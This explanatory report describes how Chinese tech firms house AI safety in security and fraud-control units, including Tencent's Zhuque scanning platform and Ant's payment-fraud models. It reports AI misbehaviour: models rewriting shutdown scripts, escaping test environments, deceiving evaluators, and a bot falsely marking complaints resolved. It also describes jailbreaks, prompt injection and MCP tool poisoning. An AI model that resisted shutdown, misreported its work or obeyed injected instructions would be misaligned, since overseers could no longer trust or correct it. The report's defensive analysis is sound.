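# How Chinese technology giants house AI safety in cybersecurity and risk-control units

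## What model safety means at these companies and why security units do it

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant Group and 360 are Chinese technology companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All five were fighting hackers, fraudsters or spammers long before they trained their first model, and the people who did that work now do much of what the companies call AI safety. Some work in security labs, which find and report weaknesses in software, devices and networks. Others work in risk control (风控, *fengkong*), which detects and blocks fraud, account theft and abuse at payment and e-commerce companies. Newer governance units, which deal with the side effects of algorithms, also do some of this work.

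The companies publish few organisation charts, so a claim about who handles what can rest on a company's own document, an outside report, or only an inference from whose name appears on a tool. The reliability of almost everything that follows depends on which of these supports it.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both, so translators have to choose. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese name of National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, and in the Chinese title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260's translators chose "safety" for the framework's title, but the law firm Haynes Boone titled its note on the document *China Publishes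 the AI Security Governance Framework*.

Other translators use both "security" and "safety" for *anquan*. In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of research institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, published a set of company pledges titled the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. Under the Chinese text, a company must name an *anquan* leader, which is translated in the English text as "a leader responsible for AI security and safety".

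A company that already has an *anquan* department can give it a new task called AI *anquan* without having to justify the choice, though the word alone does not determine how the company is organised. The word also makes public statements ambiguous. When a Chinese company announces an AI *anquan* team, that team may study a model's goals, patch the servers it runs on, or delete its political remarks.

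### Four kinds of work on one chatbot

Model safety means all work to stop an AI model from causing harm, whatever the source. At these companies it covers four kinds of work that have little in common except the name. A payment app's chatbot can illustrate all four. Suppose the bot answers questions about bills, reads invoices, and sends money when the customer asks. Sending money makes it an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

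*Prevention of misuse* is the effort to stop people from using a model to cause harm. For example, a swindler might ask a chatbot for a message that would persuade a pensioner to move her savings. If the bot refuses, he might ask for the same message as dialogue for a television drama. If that works, he has found a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Staff try to find jailbreaks before swindlers do through red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. They may also add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs and blocks what breaks a rule.

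An honest customer may give a model an invoice on which someone else has written, in white letters on a white background, an order to pay a different account. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against its user's wishes. Defending against it is part of *protection of systems and data*, which also includes guarding customer records, keeping attackers from tampering with training data, and fixing flaws in the software that runs the model.

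Another customer asks the bot about democratisation in Taiwan. The company has to keep the answer within Chinese law and state content rules, which is called *content compliance*, even though nobody is attacking anything and no money is at risk.

The remaining case involves no attacker and no forbidden subject. Engineers rewarded the bot in training for closing complaints quickly, and it learned to mark disputed payments as settled. *Alignment research* addresses such failures by trying to make a model's own goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. A guardrail that looks for fraud scripts or banned topics would pass "your complaint has been resolved", because the sentence contains neither and only the ledger shows that it is false. The extreme form of this problem is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

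Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, has a real assistant of roughly this sort, Zhixiaobao (支小宝). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, describes Zhixiaobao's defences in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a survey of industry practice. Ant built a "safety fence" of classifiers that recognise red-line content and the user's intent, emotion and topic. The classifiers sort text, so they are well suited to catching misuse and enforcing content compliance, but they would probably miss the falsely closed complaint.

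The four kinds overlap in practice, since one guardrail can block both a fraud script and a political answer. Under the heading "safety alignment", CAICT describes fine-tuning a model on pairs of questions and safe answers, then training it further to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones. A company can use these alignment techniques to teach a model mainly what to refuse.

The examples in the same survey give a rough indication of which work Chinese companies do. CAICT cites Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek for vulnerability scanning and code audits, but it names only foreign organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and OpenAI, for tests of whether models deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities. The examples may not be complete, but CAICT has good access to Chinese companies and good reason to show them at their best, so it would probably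 have cited Chinese work on these tests if it knew of any.

### The five companies

| Company | Main business | Main models | Units that handle model safety | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Qwen | Security department, AI governance lab, Qwen team | CAICT reports a governance body without naming it; the division of work is inference |
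| Tencent | Social media, games, payments | Hunyuan | Zhuque, Xuanwu and Keen security labs | CAICT credits Zhuque with an AI security tool; the part of the other two is inference |
| Baidu | Search, advertising, cloud computing | ERNIE | Security department | Inference from the security products Baidu sells for large models |
| Ant Group | Payments and consumer finance | Ling | Security and risk-control teams | CAICT describes the guardrail; the unit behind it is inference |
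| 360 | Antivirus and corporate security | 360 Zhinao | The security business itself | Inference from the company's trade |

In an outside report, CAICT writes that AI safety in large companies usually sits under one business department, which then struggles to coordinate IT, research, legal and compliance staff across the group. CAICT's heading for this problem is that a small department can hardly move a big corporation. CAICT does not specify which department, so showing that it is the security department requires other evidence.

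### Rules that make the provider answerable

Companies seldom explain why they assign a task to a particular department. Of the four likely reasons that security units handle model safety, the legal one is the best documented.

Model safety at these companies begins with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the measures on 10 July 2023 with six other central bodies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) names several of these bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 4, a provider must take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and must respect other people's health, reputation and privacy. Under Article 9, the provider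 carries the legal responsibility of a content producer, so it has little room to blame the user or the model for a bad answer.

A provider must also register a public model before launch. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the procedure. The provider tests the model against a bank of questions on risks that TC260 listed in a technical document. Regulators get access to the model before release, and both the provincial and the national office must approve it. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

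A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 imposes similar testing duties. Developers must address 31 risks and keep at least 2,000 test questions, which they must update at least once a month. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, points out that violations of "core socialist values" top the list of risks. It also examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped to write. In them, Taiwan's democratisation appears as a threat to national unity, and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

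These legal requirements are almost entirely about content compliance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns.

Under the rules, each company needs people who can filter a model's outputs, test it constantly and answer to the CAC, but it can choose which department they work in. (Separate rules on ethics review do require a committee for certain projects.) A company could give the whole job to lawyers and content moderators. The deciding factor in favour of security staff is probably TC260, a cybersecurity committee under the CAC whose drafts use the vocabulary of vulnerabilities, attacks and emergency response. Companies help write these drafts. Ten of the 17 companies that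 had signed an industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the national standard, according to China Media Project. Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group are among the drafting organisations of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI applications. It would be natural for the employees who already dealt with TC260 on network security to take on the AI drafts as well, but this is an inference, since the guide lists companies and individuals without their departments.

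### Where loss of control entered

TC260 also publishes a broader, non-binding catalogue of AI risks, now in its third version. The first version, published in September 2024, listed loss of control last among the application risks, under ethics, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The entry described an AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The countermeasures under the matching heading were filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, plus emergency controls for AI in key sectors. These measures offered engineers little they could use to address a model's goals.

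Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with finer risk categories and a grading scheme, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards office. Sheehan and Singer found that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first, and that the proposed remedies for extreme situations include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Circuit breakers, which are familiar to people who run payment systems, stop a process that has gone wrong without identifying the cause.

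The third version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. TC260 wrote it with help from research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The 2024 text had four governing principles, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Alongside hallucination and injection attacks, its list of risks inherent in models includes behaviour that departs from expectations: a model that breaks rules to finish a task, takes system permissions without authorisation, deceives its evaluators, hides its real abilities or refuses orders. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. Version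 3.0 also adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and an entry on agents that start cyberattacks of their own accord while pursuing a legitimate task.

The framework from TC260, a cybersecurity committee, still lists escape from human control among the wider social risks. But it now also puts part of the subject under model security and describes that part as something engineers can observe and test. If companies sort their work by TC260's headings, their security units will become responsible for it. The framework does not oblige companies to do this. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow, without mandatory force.

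### Staff and tools already in place

Law only partly explains why security units do this work, because a company under legal pressure also needs a unit that can start quickly, and security units could. In CAICT's account of red teaming, a professional security team designs attacks from the attacker's point of view and probes the model much as testers probe a network. AI Infra Guard, a tool CAICT credits to Tencent's Zhuque Lab, does ordinary vulnerability scanning on AI software. It identifies 30 kinds of component by their digital fingerprints and checks them for vulnerabilities. The classifiers around Zhixiaobao also resemble the way a fraud team sorts messages and transactions, though CAICT does not make this comparison.

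The overlap in skills is well documented, but the claim that companies assigned the work because of it is an inference. It is the most plausible of the four explanations, if only because it would hold in any country and under any regulations.

CAICT sees limits to this overlap. It doubts that companies' existing systems for managing information, network and data security can cope with AI. Conventional data-security rules, for example, often don't cover where training data came from or how it was cleaned. CAICT also argues that static defence and after-the-fact patching fail when the model itself makes errors of judgement or is misaligned, since there may be no known vulnerability to patch. A security unit can therefore be an obvious place for the work that overlaps with security but a doubtful one for the rest, which affects what its researchers choose to study.

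### The commitments of 2024 and 2025

All five companies were among the 17 that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024. The alliance is close to official. CAICT led its founding in 2017, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and 360 were among its 29 vice-chairs when New America's *Translation* described it. The first of the six commitments is to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security and set up specialised teams for risk assessment and governance. The others cover testing and red teaming before release, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier research.

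The security labs and fraud teams are years older than the pledge, and Chinese companies had been registering models for more than a year when they signed it, so the first commitment is unlikely to be the origin of the present arrangement. A company could also keep the promise by giving an existing security manager a second title. The pledge documents an expectation that somebody be in charge. A reasonable guess is that it also strengthened the position of units already doing the work.

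The Chinese companies' AI safety commitments lean toward work that security departments were already doing. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments that mostly Western developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and finds strong similarities, including red teaming and transparency. The Chinese commitments go further on the security of data and infrastructure, which includes encryption, access control and penetration tests. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are thresholds of dangerous capability that a developer promises not to cross, and the Chinese commitments have none.

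CnAISDA's version of July 2025 kept the first five commitments, changed the sixth, and added a seventh on international cooperation. In the 2024 version of the sixth, the signatories promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as agents. The corresponding passage in CnAISDA's version has them assess the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) finds slightly more emphasis on frontier safety overall, but notes that the new text no longer mentions agents and leaves the frontier risks undefined. The new wording also shifts the concern from systems that may escape control to people who misuse them, which is the sort of danger security staff know best. The text does not show whether anyone intended this shift, which ran opposite to TC260's direction at the time.

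The commitments also produced the closest thing to a public account of the companies' safety teams. In July 2025, 18 signatories disclosed 43 practices through a CAICT website, on topics including team structure, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI judged the disclosures generic, with little detail on individual companies. CAICT's own account of the exercise gives totals and topics but does not name the 18 companies. Elsewhere in its survey, CAICT mentions that Tencent and Alibaba have set up governance bodies for AI safety, but does not give their names, rank or reporting lines. The survey does not describe how Baidu, Ant and 360 organise their teams.

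By then the list of signatories had grown from 17 to 22, and two of the five newcomers, Qi An-Xin and Sangfor, are cybersecurity companies. Outside observers were cautious about what the signatures meant. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says CnAISDA has no dedicated staff or budget and has done little of substance about global-scale risks. Companies have nevertheless continued to make pledges, including a pact on AI agents and personal data that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba signed in July 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

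### Security as a product

The remaining reason is money. A bank or hospital that builds a service on somebody else's model usually knows little about its training data or parameters. According to CAICT, such a customer can only add controls afterwards, in the form of an external knowledge base or a guardrail. This creates a market for security products, which the five companies sell. Tencent offers vulnerability monitoring based on an inventory of a customer's AI components. Ant's technology arm has a detector for AI face-swapping in financial services, with reported accuracy above 98% on several test sets. Baidu and 360 both market security packages for large models. Some customers build their own tools instead, as the Postal Savings Bank of China did with a filter made from a sensitive-word list and a small fine-tuned model.

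The products are documented, but it is an inference that the prospect of selling them led the companies to put model safety in security units. The security divisions may already have had the work and then added it to what they sold. The case for a sales motive is strongest for 360, which has sold security from the beginning. At the other companies, the incentive probably does more to keep the work in security units than it did to put it there. A company can charge for guardrails on models it didn't build, whereas alignment research mostly improves its own models and is hard to bill for.

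## Tencent: the Keen, Xuanwu and Zhuque security labs

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, has three security labs that now work on AI. Keen is best known for hacking cars and Xuanwu for analysing flaws in widely used software. Zhuque specialises in AI.

Of the three labs, Zhuque has the best-documented place in the company. Tencent founded it in 2019 under the Security Platform Department, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us*. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) lists Yang Yong as head of that department and Zheng Xing as head of the lab. Yang already ran the department in 2019, according to the news site Huanqiu's article on a Tencent security conference. The same article names Lü Yiping as director of "Tencent Security Keen Lab", and Xuanwu's researchers used to sign their posts "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab". The shared "Tencent Security" brand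 suggests that Keen and Xuanwu may belong to the same department, separate from Zhuque's, but a brand name is weak evidence of reporting lines. Xuanwu's website, which opens with the post *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, gives neither a founding date nor the name of a head.

### Keen and the Tesla

In March 2019 Keen published three attacks on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S. The lab had broken into the Autopilot computer remotely the year before, and Tesla had fixed those flaws. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the researchers again took control of the computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. The other two attacks manipulated what the car's cameras saw, and an attacker could carry them out without breaking into the car.

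Both used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misreads them. Keen's paper reproduces the standard illustration, from a 2014 study by Goodfellow and colleagues. A neural network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added faint, calculated noise that left the picture looking the same to a person, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

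Keen began with Tesla's windscreen wipers. Many cars detect rain with an optical sensor, but Tesla used a camera and a neural network that scored each image from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of water. The researchers treated the network as a black box. They made 50 patterns of random noise, added each to the same image and noted the car's rain score. They then repeatedly adjusted each pattern towards a mix of its own best version so far and the best version that any pattern had reached. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, above the roughly 0.25 needed, and the wipers started. The altered image was hard to tell from the original by eye.

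The researchers couldn't alter every pixel of a real street, so for a physical version they placed a television in the camera's view and searched for an image to show on it. Black and white speckles did little, but a cell-like texture that graphics artists use to imitate stone and water had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

For the lane attack, Keen first tried to make Autopilot miss a lane line, but succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. The researchers concluded that lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-hidden lines. They then wondered whether software that could detect a lane from partial markings might also detect one that didn't exist. It did when they added three tiny squares to a camera image. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at a real intersection. Autopilot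 treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right and followed them across the intersection into the oncoming lane.

Tesla told reporters that it had fixed the steering flaw. It called the adversarial attack unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. It gave the same reason for calling the lane test "not a real-world concern" in a statement quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*. Separately, it noted that the researchers had altered the road around the car. The report didn't qualify for Tesla's bug bounty, but the company praised the research (InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*), and Elon Musk commended the lab (Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves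 Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked*, 2019). Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also said the attack was outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

Tesla's reply is reasonable about attackers, because a person who wants to cause a crash has easier ways than calibrated stickers. It is less convincing about the car itself, because worn paint or leftover tape could conceivably form a similar pattern by accident. Keen's suggested remedy would cover that case too, because a car that knows a lane leads into oncoming traffic should ignore the lane, however the marks got there.

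### Xuanwu and inherited code

One of Xuanwu's early cases concerned WinRAR, a popular file-compression program. Nadav Grossman, a researcher at the security company Check Point, had found that WinRAR opened one old archive format with a 19-year-old software library, not updated since 2006. The library lacked the usual protections against exploitation and had a directory traversal flaw, which let a malicious archive write files outside the folder the user had chosen. An attacker could use this to run a program on the victim's computer or obtain scrambled passwords. Tencent Xuanwu Lab then investigated the flaw at internet scale. In another case from that period, its researcher Ke Liu showed that a newly fixed flaw in Adobe's PDF reader bypassed a fix Adobe had made six years earlier.

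Both cases concern old code inside a product that people trust, and some of Xuanwu's AI research continues the theme. In a Tencent Xuanwu Lab post dated 28 February 2026, Tianchu Chen examined coding agents, which write software, choose its components, handle files and run commands. Chen tested the leading tools and their underlying models and found several common kinds of insecure decision. The post focuses on risks to the software supply chain, which Chen named "ghost dependencies" because their effects are persistent and hard to see. An agent can make a bad choice without an attacker's involvement, although an attacker may exploit it later. This work is closer to the study of model behavior than Xuanwu's background would suggest.

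Xuanwu has also studied the browsers that AI companies run on their servers so that chatbots can read the web. A flaw in such a browser gives an attacker initial access to the data centre instead of to one user's laptop. The lab tested several large AI products, reconstructed typical attacks and released SEChrome, an open-source protective layer.

Xuanwu's most recent results come from Atuin AI, a system that finds software flaws. It solved 1,265 of the 1,506 tasks (84.0%) in CyberGym, a benchmark of software-vulnerability tasks. The lab built Atuin on GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, rather than on Tencent's own Hunyuan. Zhipu had reported a score of 68.7% for the same model running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Xuanwu attributes the 15.3-point gap to system design, security skills and control of the workflow. A developer that tests only the bare model could therefore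 underestimate what a skilled team can do with it.

### Zhuque's move to language models

Zhuque now lists its fields as the security of large language models and AI agents, the use of AI for security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. Its earlier work dealt with image classifiers and the systems used to train them. The lab's AI Threat Matrix, published as *AISecMatrix*, classifies attacks on AI systems and is modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques that network defenders use. It covers flaws in the software a model depends on, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, adversarial examples and the theft of a finished model. One entry cites research in which flipping 13 of an image classifier's 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 70% to the level of random guessing. The matrix also gives defensive advice for each technique, such as checking where a model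 file came from before loading it.

The matrix explicitly describes threats from the attacker's perspective. It lists "model misjudgment" among its last entries, but as the result of an attack, so it offers little help to an engineer whose model has learned something wrong from clean data.

Tencent told Pandaily (*Tencent Launches AI-Generated Content Detection Tools for Images and Text*) that Zhuque first built its content detectors to improve the training data for Hunyuan. The image detector, trained on 1.4 million real and generated samples, picks up traces that real photographs lack, such as dense bright spots in textures. The text detector estimates how far a passage overlaps with what AI models would have written. Tencent Cloud offers the text detector to developers and can return a confidence score for each paragraph. Text from an unfamiliar model, or text that a person has edited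 heavily, would presumably be harder to catch.

In *Time for an AI Health Check?*, a September 2025 post, Tencent Zhuque Lab compares a language model's guardrail to a primary school pupil supervising a doctoral student. Guardrails have to be small and cheap, so an attacker can phrase a request in a way that the model interprets correctly but the guardrail does not. The lab is also pessimistic about alignment, citing an award-winning paper which found that larger and more thoroughly trained models revert more strongly towards their original behaviour after correction.

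Zhuque takes that finding as a reason to test earlier and more often, rather than to study why the correction fails to hold. It offers its own platform for the testing.

### AI-Infra-Guard, layer by layer

Zhuque releases the platform, AI-Infra-Guard, as open-source software. It is built on the idea that different faults need different evidence. A version number can show that a server is out of date, but measuring how well a model resists jailbreaks takes many attempts. Yang and colleagues therefore divide an AI agent into four layers and check each differently.

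The bottom layer is infrastructure, meaning the programs that run models and connect them to networks. The user enters the network address of a running service. The scanner identifies the program from clues such as the title or icon of its web page, retrieves the version and checks both against a list of known flaws. It then produces an inventory with matching flaws, repair advice and a security score. In the June 2026 paper, the list has 1,443 rules for 75 components. The project's own guide, Tencent's *A.I.G*, already gives more than 1,600 known flaws and over 100 components. Yang and colleagues point out that such counts measure scope, not effectiveness.

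The findings at this layer vary in strength. In the strongest case, the scanner requests a file that should be private and confirms that real configuration data comes back. Most rules (1,356) compare version numbers, and the other 87 raise an alarm whenever a component is present, whatever its version. If the scanner can't read a version number, it reports every flaw that might apply, because the designers preferred false alarms to missed flaws.

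The scanner will still miss flaws that nobody has catalogued, because it has no rules for them. It probably also misses some because of how it handles irregular version numbers. It treats a program labelled "latest" as newer than any numbered version, so a copy installed a year ago under that label could pass as up to date.

The second layer is tools and protocols. Many agents connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server sends the model a plain-language description of each tool, which the model treats as trusted. Whoever controls the server can hide instructions in that description, an attack known as tool poisoning.

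For this layer, the user submits either the server's source code or a link to a live server. A language model does the checking because no fixed pattern can establish that a tool matches its description. The model first identifies the project's purpose, then checks the code for flaws, then reviews its findings and discards the false ones. Its instructions describe ten kinds of flaw in ordinary prose, along with the cases it should not report. Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to these exclusions because the model's main failing is over-reporting. A live server provides no code, so the model reads the tool descriptions, calls the tools and judges only their responses. The output is a list of flaws with evidence, severity and suggested repairs.

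The checker is itself vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads text that an attacker may have written. The platform instructs the model to treat all such text as data, and it blocks access to files outside the project. The designers also accepted that the report may omit weaknesses that matter only to someone already using the machine, because their rules require the model to drop or downgrade any flaw that an attacker can't trigger over a network.

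The same approach covers skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. The scanner reads a skill without running it and classes it as normal, suspicious or malicious. Yang and colleagues give measured results only for this part of the platform. Their test, SkillTrustBench, has 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills on public marketplaces. They kept the scanner's instructions fixed and changed the language model that carried them out.

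| Model inside the scanner | Bad skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% | 5 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 9 |

Yang and colleagues infer that a better model improves detection with no change to the scanner. The ranking only partly supports this, because GPT 5.5 finished last, behind models built to be small and cheap. It raised too many false alarms, which suggests that the instructions suit some models better than others. The leaderboard also includes no rival scanners, and Zhuque helped create the test, together with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The figures show that the method works on this collection of skills, but not whether it works better than other methods.

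The third layer is the behaviour of a finished agent, such as a customer-service bot. The user connects the agent to a second agent, which plays the role of an attacker. The attacker first finds out what its target can do, then tries to extract secrets, misuse tools, plant instructions in documents and reach other people's data. It starts with mild requests, becomes more forceful only after a refusal, and stops looking for a given kind of flaw once it has found one, because every exchange costs money. The user receives the conversations that exposed each weakness and a count of the messages used.

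Where possible, the platform uses a mechanical check, rather than the attacking agent's judgment, to decide whether an attack worked. For example, to test whether the target will fetch a forbidden address, the attacker directs it to a page containing a known code, and the test counts as a success only if the code appears in the reply. Access to other people's data is harder to judge because it depends on who is entitled to see what.

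Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested the agent software DeepSeek Harness for prompt injection over 14,560 runs. It found that several ways of hiding instructions, including inside skills, had high success rates. A summary of the trial appears alongside the lab's *Vghost*.

An attacker that works only through conversation will miss harm that doesn't show up in the conversation. The payment bot that marked disputed payments as settled would pass its test, because the bot would reveal no secret and obey no planted instruction.

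The model itself is at the top. The user connects a model and chooses a set of harmful requests and methods for disguising them. Some methods rewrite a request by a fixed rule, while others use a second model to hold a conversation with the target. A third model judges whether the target gave a harmful answer. The output is a success rate for each combination of harm and method, with a record of every attempt. A company can use these results to compare models or add the failures to its next round of training.

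The platform has sixteen sets of requests, with about 7,250 prompts in total. Two sets contain nearly three quarters of the prompts, so an average over all prompts would mostly reflect those two. The judge is also a language model and can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues do not report its error rate.

This layer measures what they call "alignment robustness", the model's ability to keep refusing under pressure. That is narrower than alignment in the sense of a model having the goals its developers intended. They also use "loss of control" narrowly. According to the credits, Yang Yong proposed automated assessment of "loss-of-control risks" in agents by extending the platform to cover execution risk, tool misuse and the limits of an agent's permissions. An agent that exceeds its permissions is out of control in one sense, and engineers can test permissions today. But the platform has no test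 for an agent that resists correction or behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

In September 2025 Tencent Zhuque Lab reported that it had scanned thousands of MCP projects, some of them from Tencent's own businesses, and found more than 4,000 risks and coding flaws. Tencent thanks users of AI-Infra-Guard at DeepSeek and the bank ICBC, among others. It also warns users not to put the platform on a public network because it has no login, which is one of the main problems its infrastructure scanner looks for in other services.

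### Hunyuan's safety training and the power to delay a release

No public document identifies who does safety training for Hunyuan. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a model with 389 billion parameters, in a second stage to follow instructions and favour answers that people prefer. Developers usually teach a model what to refuse at this stage. The Hunyuan team most likely did this itself, but that is an inference from the common practice of including refusal examples in the same training as everything else.

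Zhuque appears to play a supporting role. The lab's detectors helped to clean Hunyuan's training data. ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) lists the Hunyuan team and Zhuque as separate co-authors of the report, which came from Tencent's policy institute. The credits for AI-Infra-Guard list people who assess the safety of language models, but nobody who trains one. Zhuque probably tests Hunyuan models and passes the results to the team that trains them. How often it does so, and whether before or after release, is not public.

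Less evidence is available on the other two labs. Keen contributed to AI-Infra-Guard, as did the security teams of WeChat and of FIT, Tencent's financial technology business, so the labs evidently cooperate. Xuanwu has tested other companies' AI products and agents. Neither fact connects either lab to the safety of Hunyuan.

No public document shows whether the labs can delay a release. In its principles for responsible AI, Tencent says that it sets "safety red lines" and has a process for finding and handling risks during development, deployment and operation. Presumably somebody can stop a product that crosses a red line, since the red lines would otherwise have little effect, but the principles don't specify whether that is a security lab, the Hunyuan team, an ethics committee or a senior executive.

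The state can delay a model's launch because registration includes a mandatory security assessment, as Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*. If Zhuque produces test results for that assessment, a bad result could delay a launch even without a formal veto from the lab. The lab's published tools suggest a more modest role. In June 2026 it released a security drill for agents and invited developers and business teams to run it before launch. It described the drill as lightweight help and did not say that anyone at Tencent has to pass it.

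## Ant Group: from payment-fraud control to the Tianjian model safety platform

Ant Group's model safety work grew out of its payments business. Its app, Alipay, began in 2004 as an escrow service that held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, because strangers trading online had little reason to trust each other. Ant's security staff focused on detecting fraudulent payments, whereas Tencent's labs became known for breaking into other companies' products.

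Ant's risk-control software was once part of the payment system. Ant split it off as a separate service and then rebuilt it several times, according to *Evolution of Ant Group's Risk Control Platforms and Data Security Strategies*, an article from AntTech, the company's technology channel. Ant designed the fifth generation, AlphaRisk, to run with as little human help as possible.

### How Alipay judges a payment

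When a customer confirms a transfer of, say, 2,000 yuan to a stranger, Alipay holds the payment until a separate server has checked it for signs of fraud. *TitAnt* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how this check worked at the time.

The server looks up 52 stored signals that staff picked by hand, such as the user's age and gender and the city the transfer comes from. It also looks up the user's position in the network of past transfers. Ant had found that about 70% of fraudsters cheat more than once, so victims who have never dealt with each other often have a recipient in common.

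Ant captures such links by building a network from 90 days of transfers, with a point for each user and an arrow for each transfer. A program takes 100 random walks of 50 steps from each point. An algorithm originally built for language then treats each walk as a sentence and each user as a word. It describes each user with 32 numbers, which are similar for users who often appear near each other in the walks.

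A model made of 400 small decision trees combines the signals and the network data into a probability of fraud. In an example from the paper, a transfer scores 99%, so the server sends an alert, and Alipay interrupts the payment and notifies the payer. This must all happen within tens of milliseconds.

The feedback comes from victims, who file a report with evidence when they realise they have paid a swindler. Ant examines the report and, if the evidence supports it, can restrict or lock the swindler's account, although getting the money back is difficult. The report also gives Ant a labelled example for training. Since reports arrive too late for the model to learn from payments as they happen, Ant trains a new model every day on two weeks of labelled transfers.

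Cao and colleagues compared several methods on a week of real transfers from April 2017. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. These are the results for 10 April:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detector, trained without fraud reports | 10.3% |
| Rules learned from past fraud | 44.6% |
| Decision trees with the 52 signals | 56.8% |
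| Decision trees with the signals and the network data | 61.4% |

The anomaly detector probably did badly because most unusual payments are legitimate. The better methods all needed to learn from confirmed cases, which are plentiful for fraud because people who lose money tend to complain. A chatbot that gives subtly wrong answers would draw fewer complaints, so there would be fewer examples to learn from.

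AlphaRisk doesn't always block a suspicious payment. AntTech's *AutoPilot* describes a module that chooses an extra check to suit the customer and the risk. If a thief tries to pay in a shop with a stolen phone, the module tends to choose face recognition. More checks stop more fraud but also bother more honest customers, so AutoPilot searches for a compromise. It starts with random policies, scores each on measures including how much risk it covers and how many people it disturbs, and then combines and varies the best ones. During the 2017 Double 11 shopping festival, it automatically adjusted the strength of the controls as sales and attacks rose and fell.

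### Ant's figures for speed and losses

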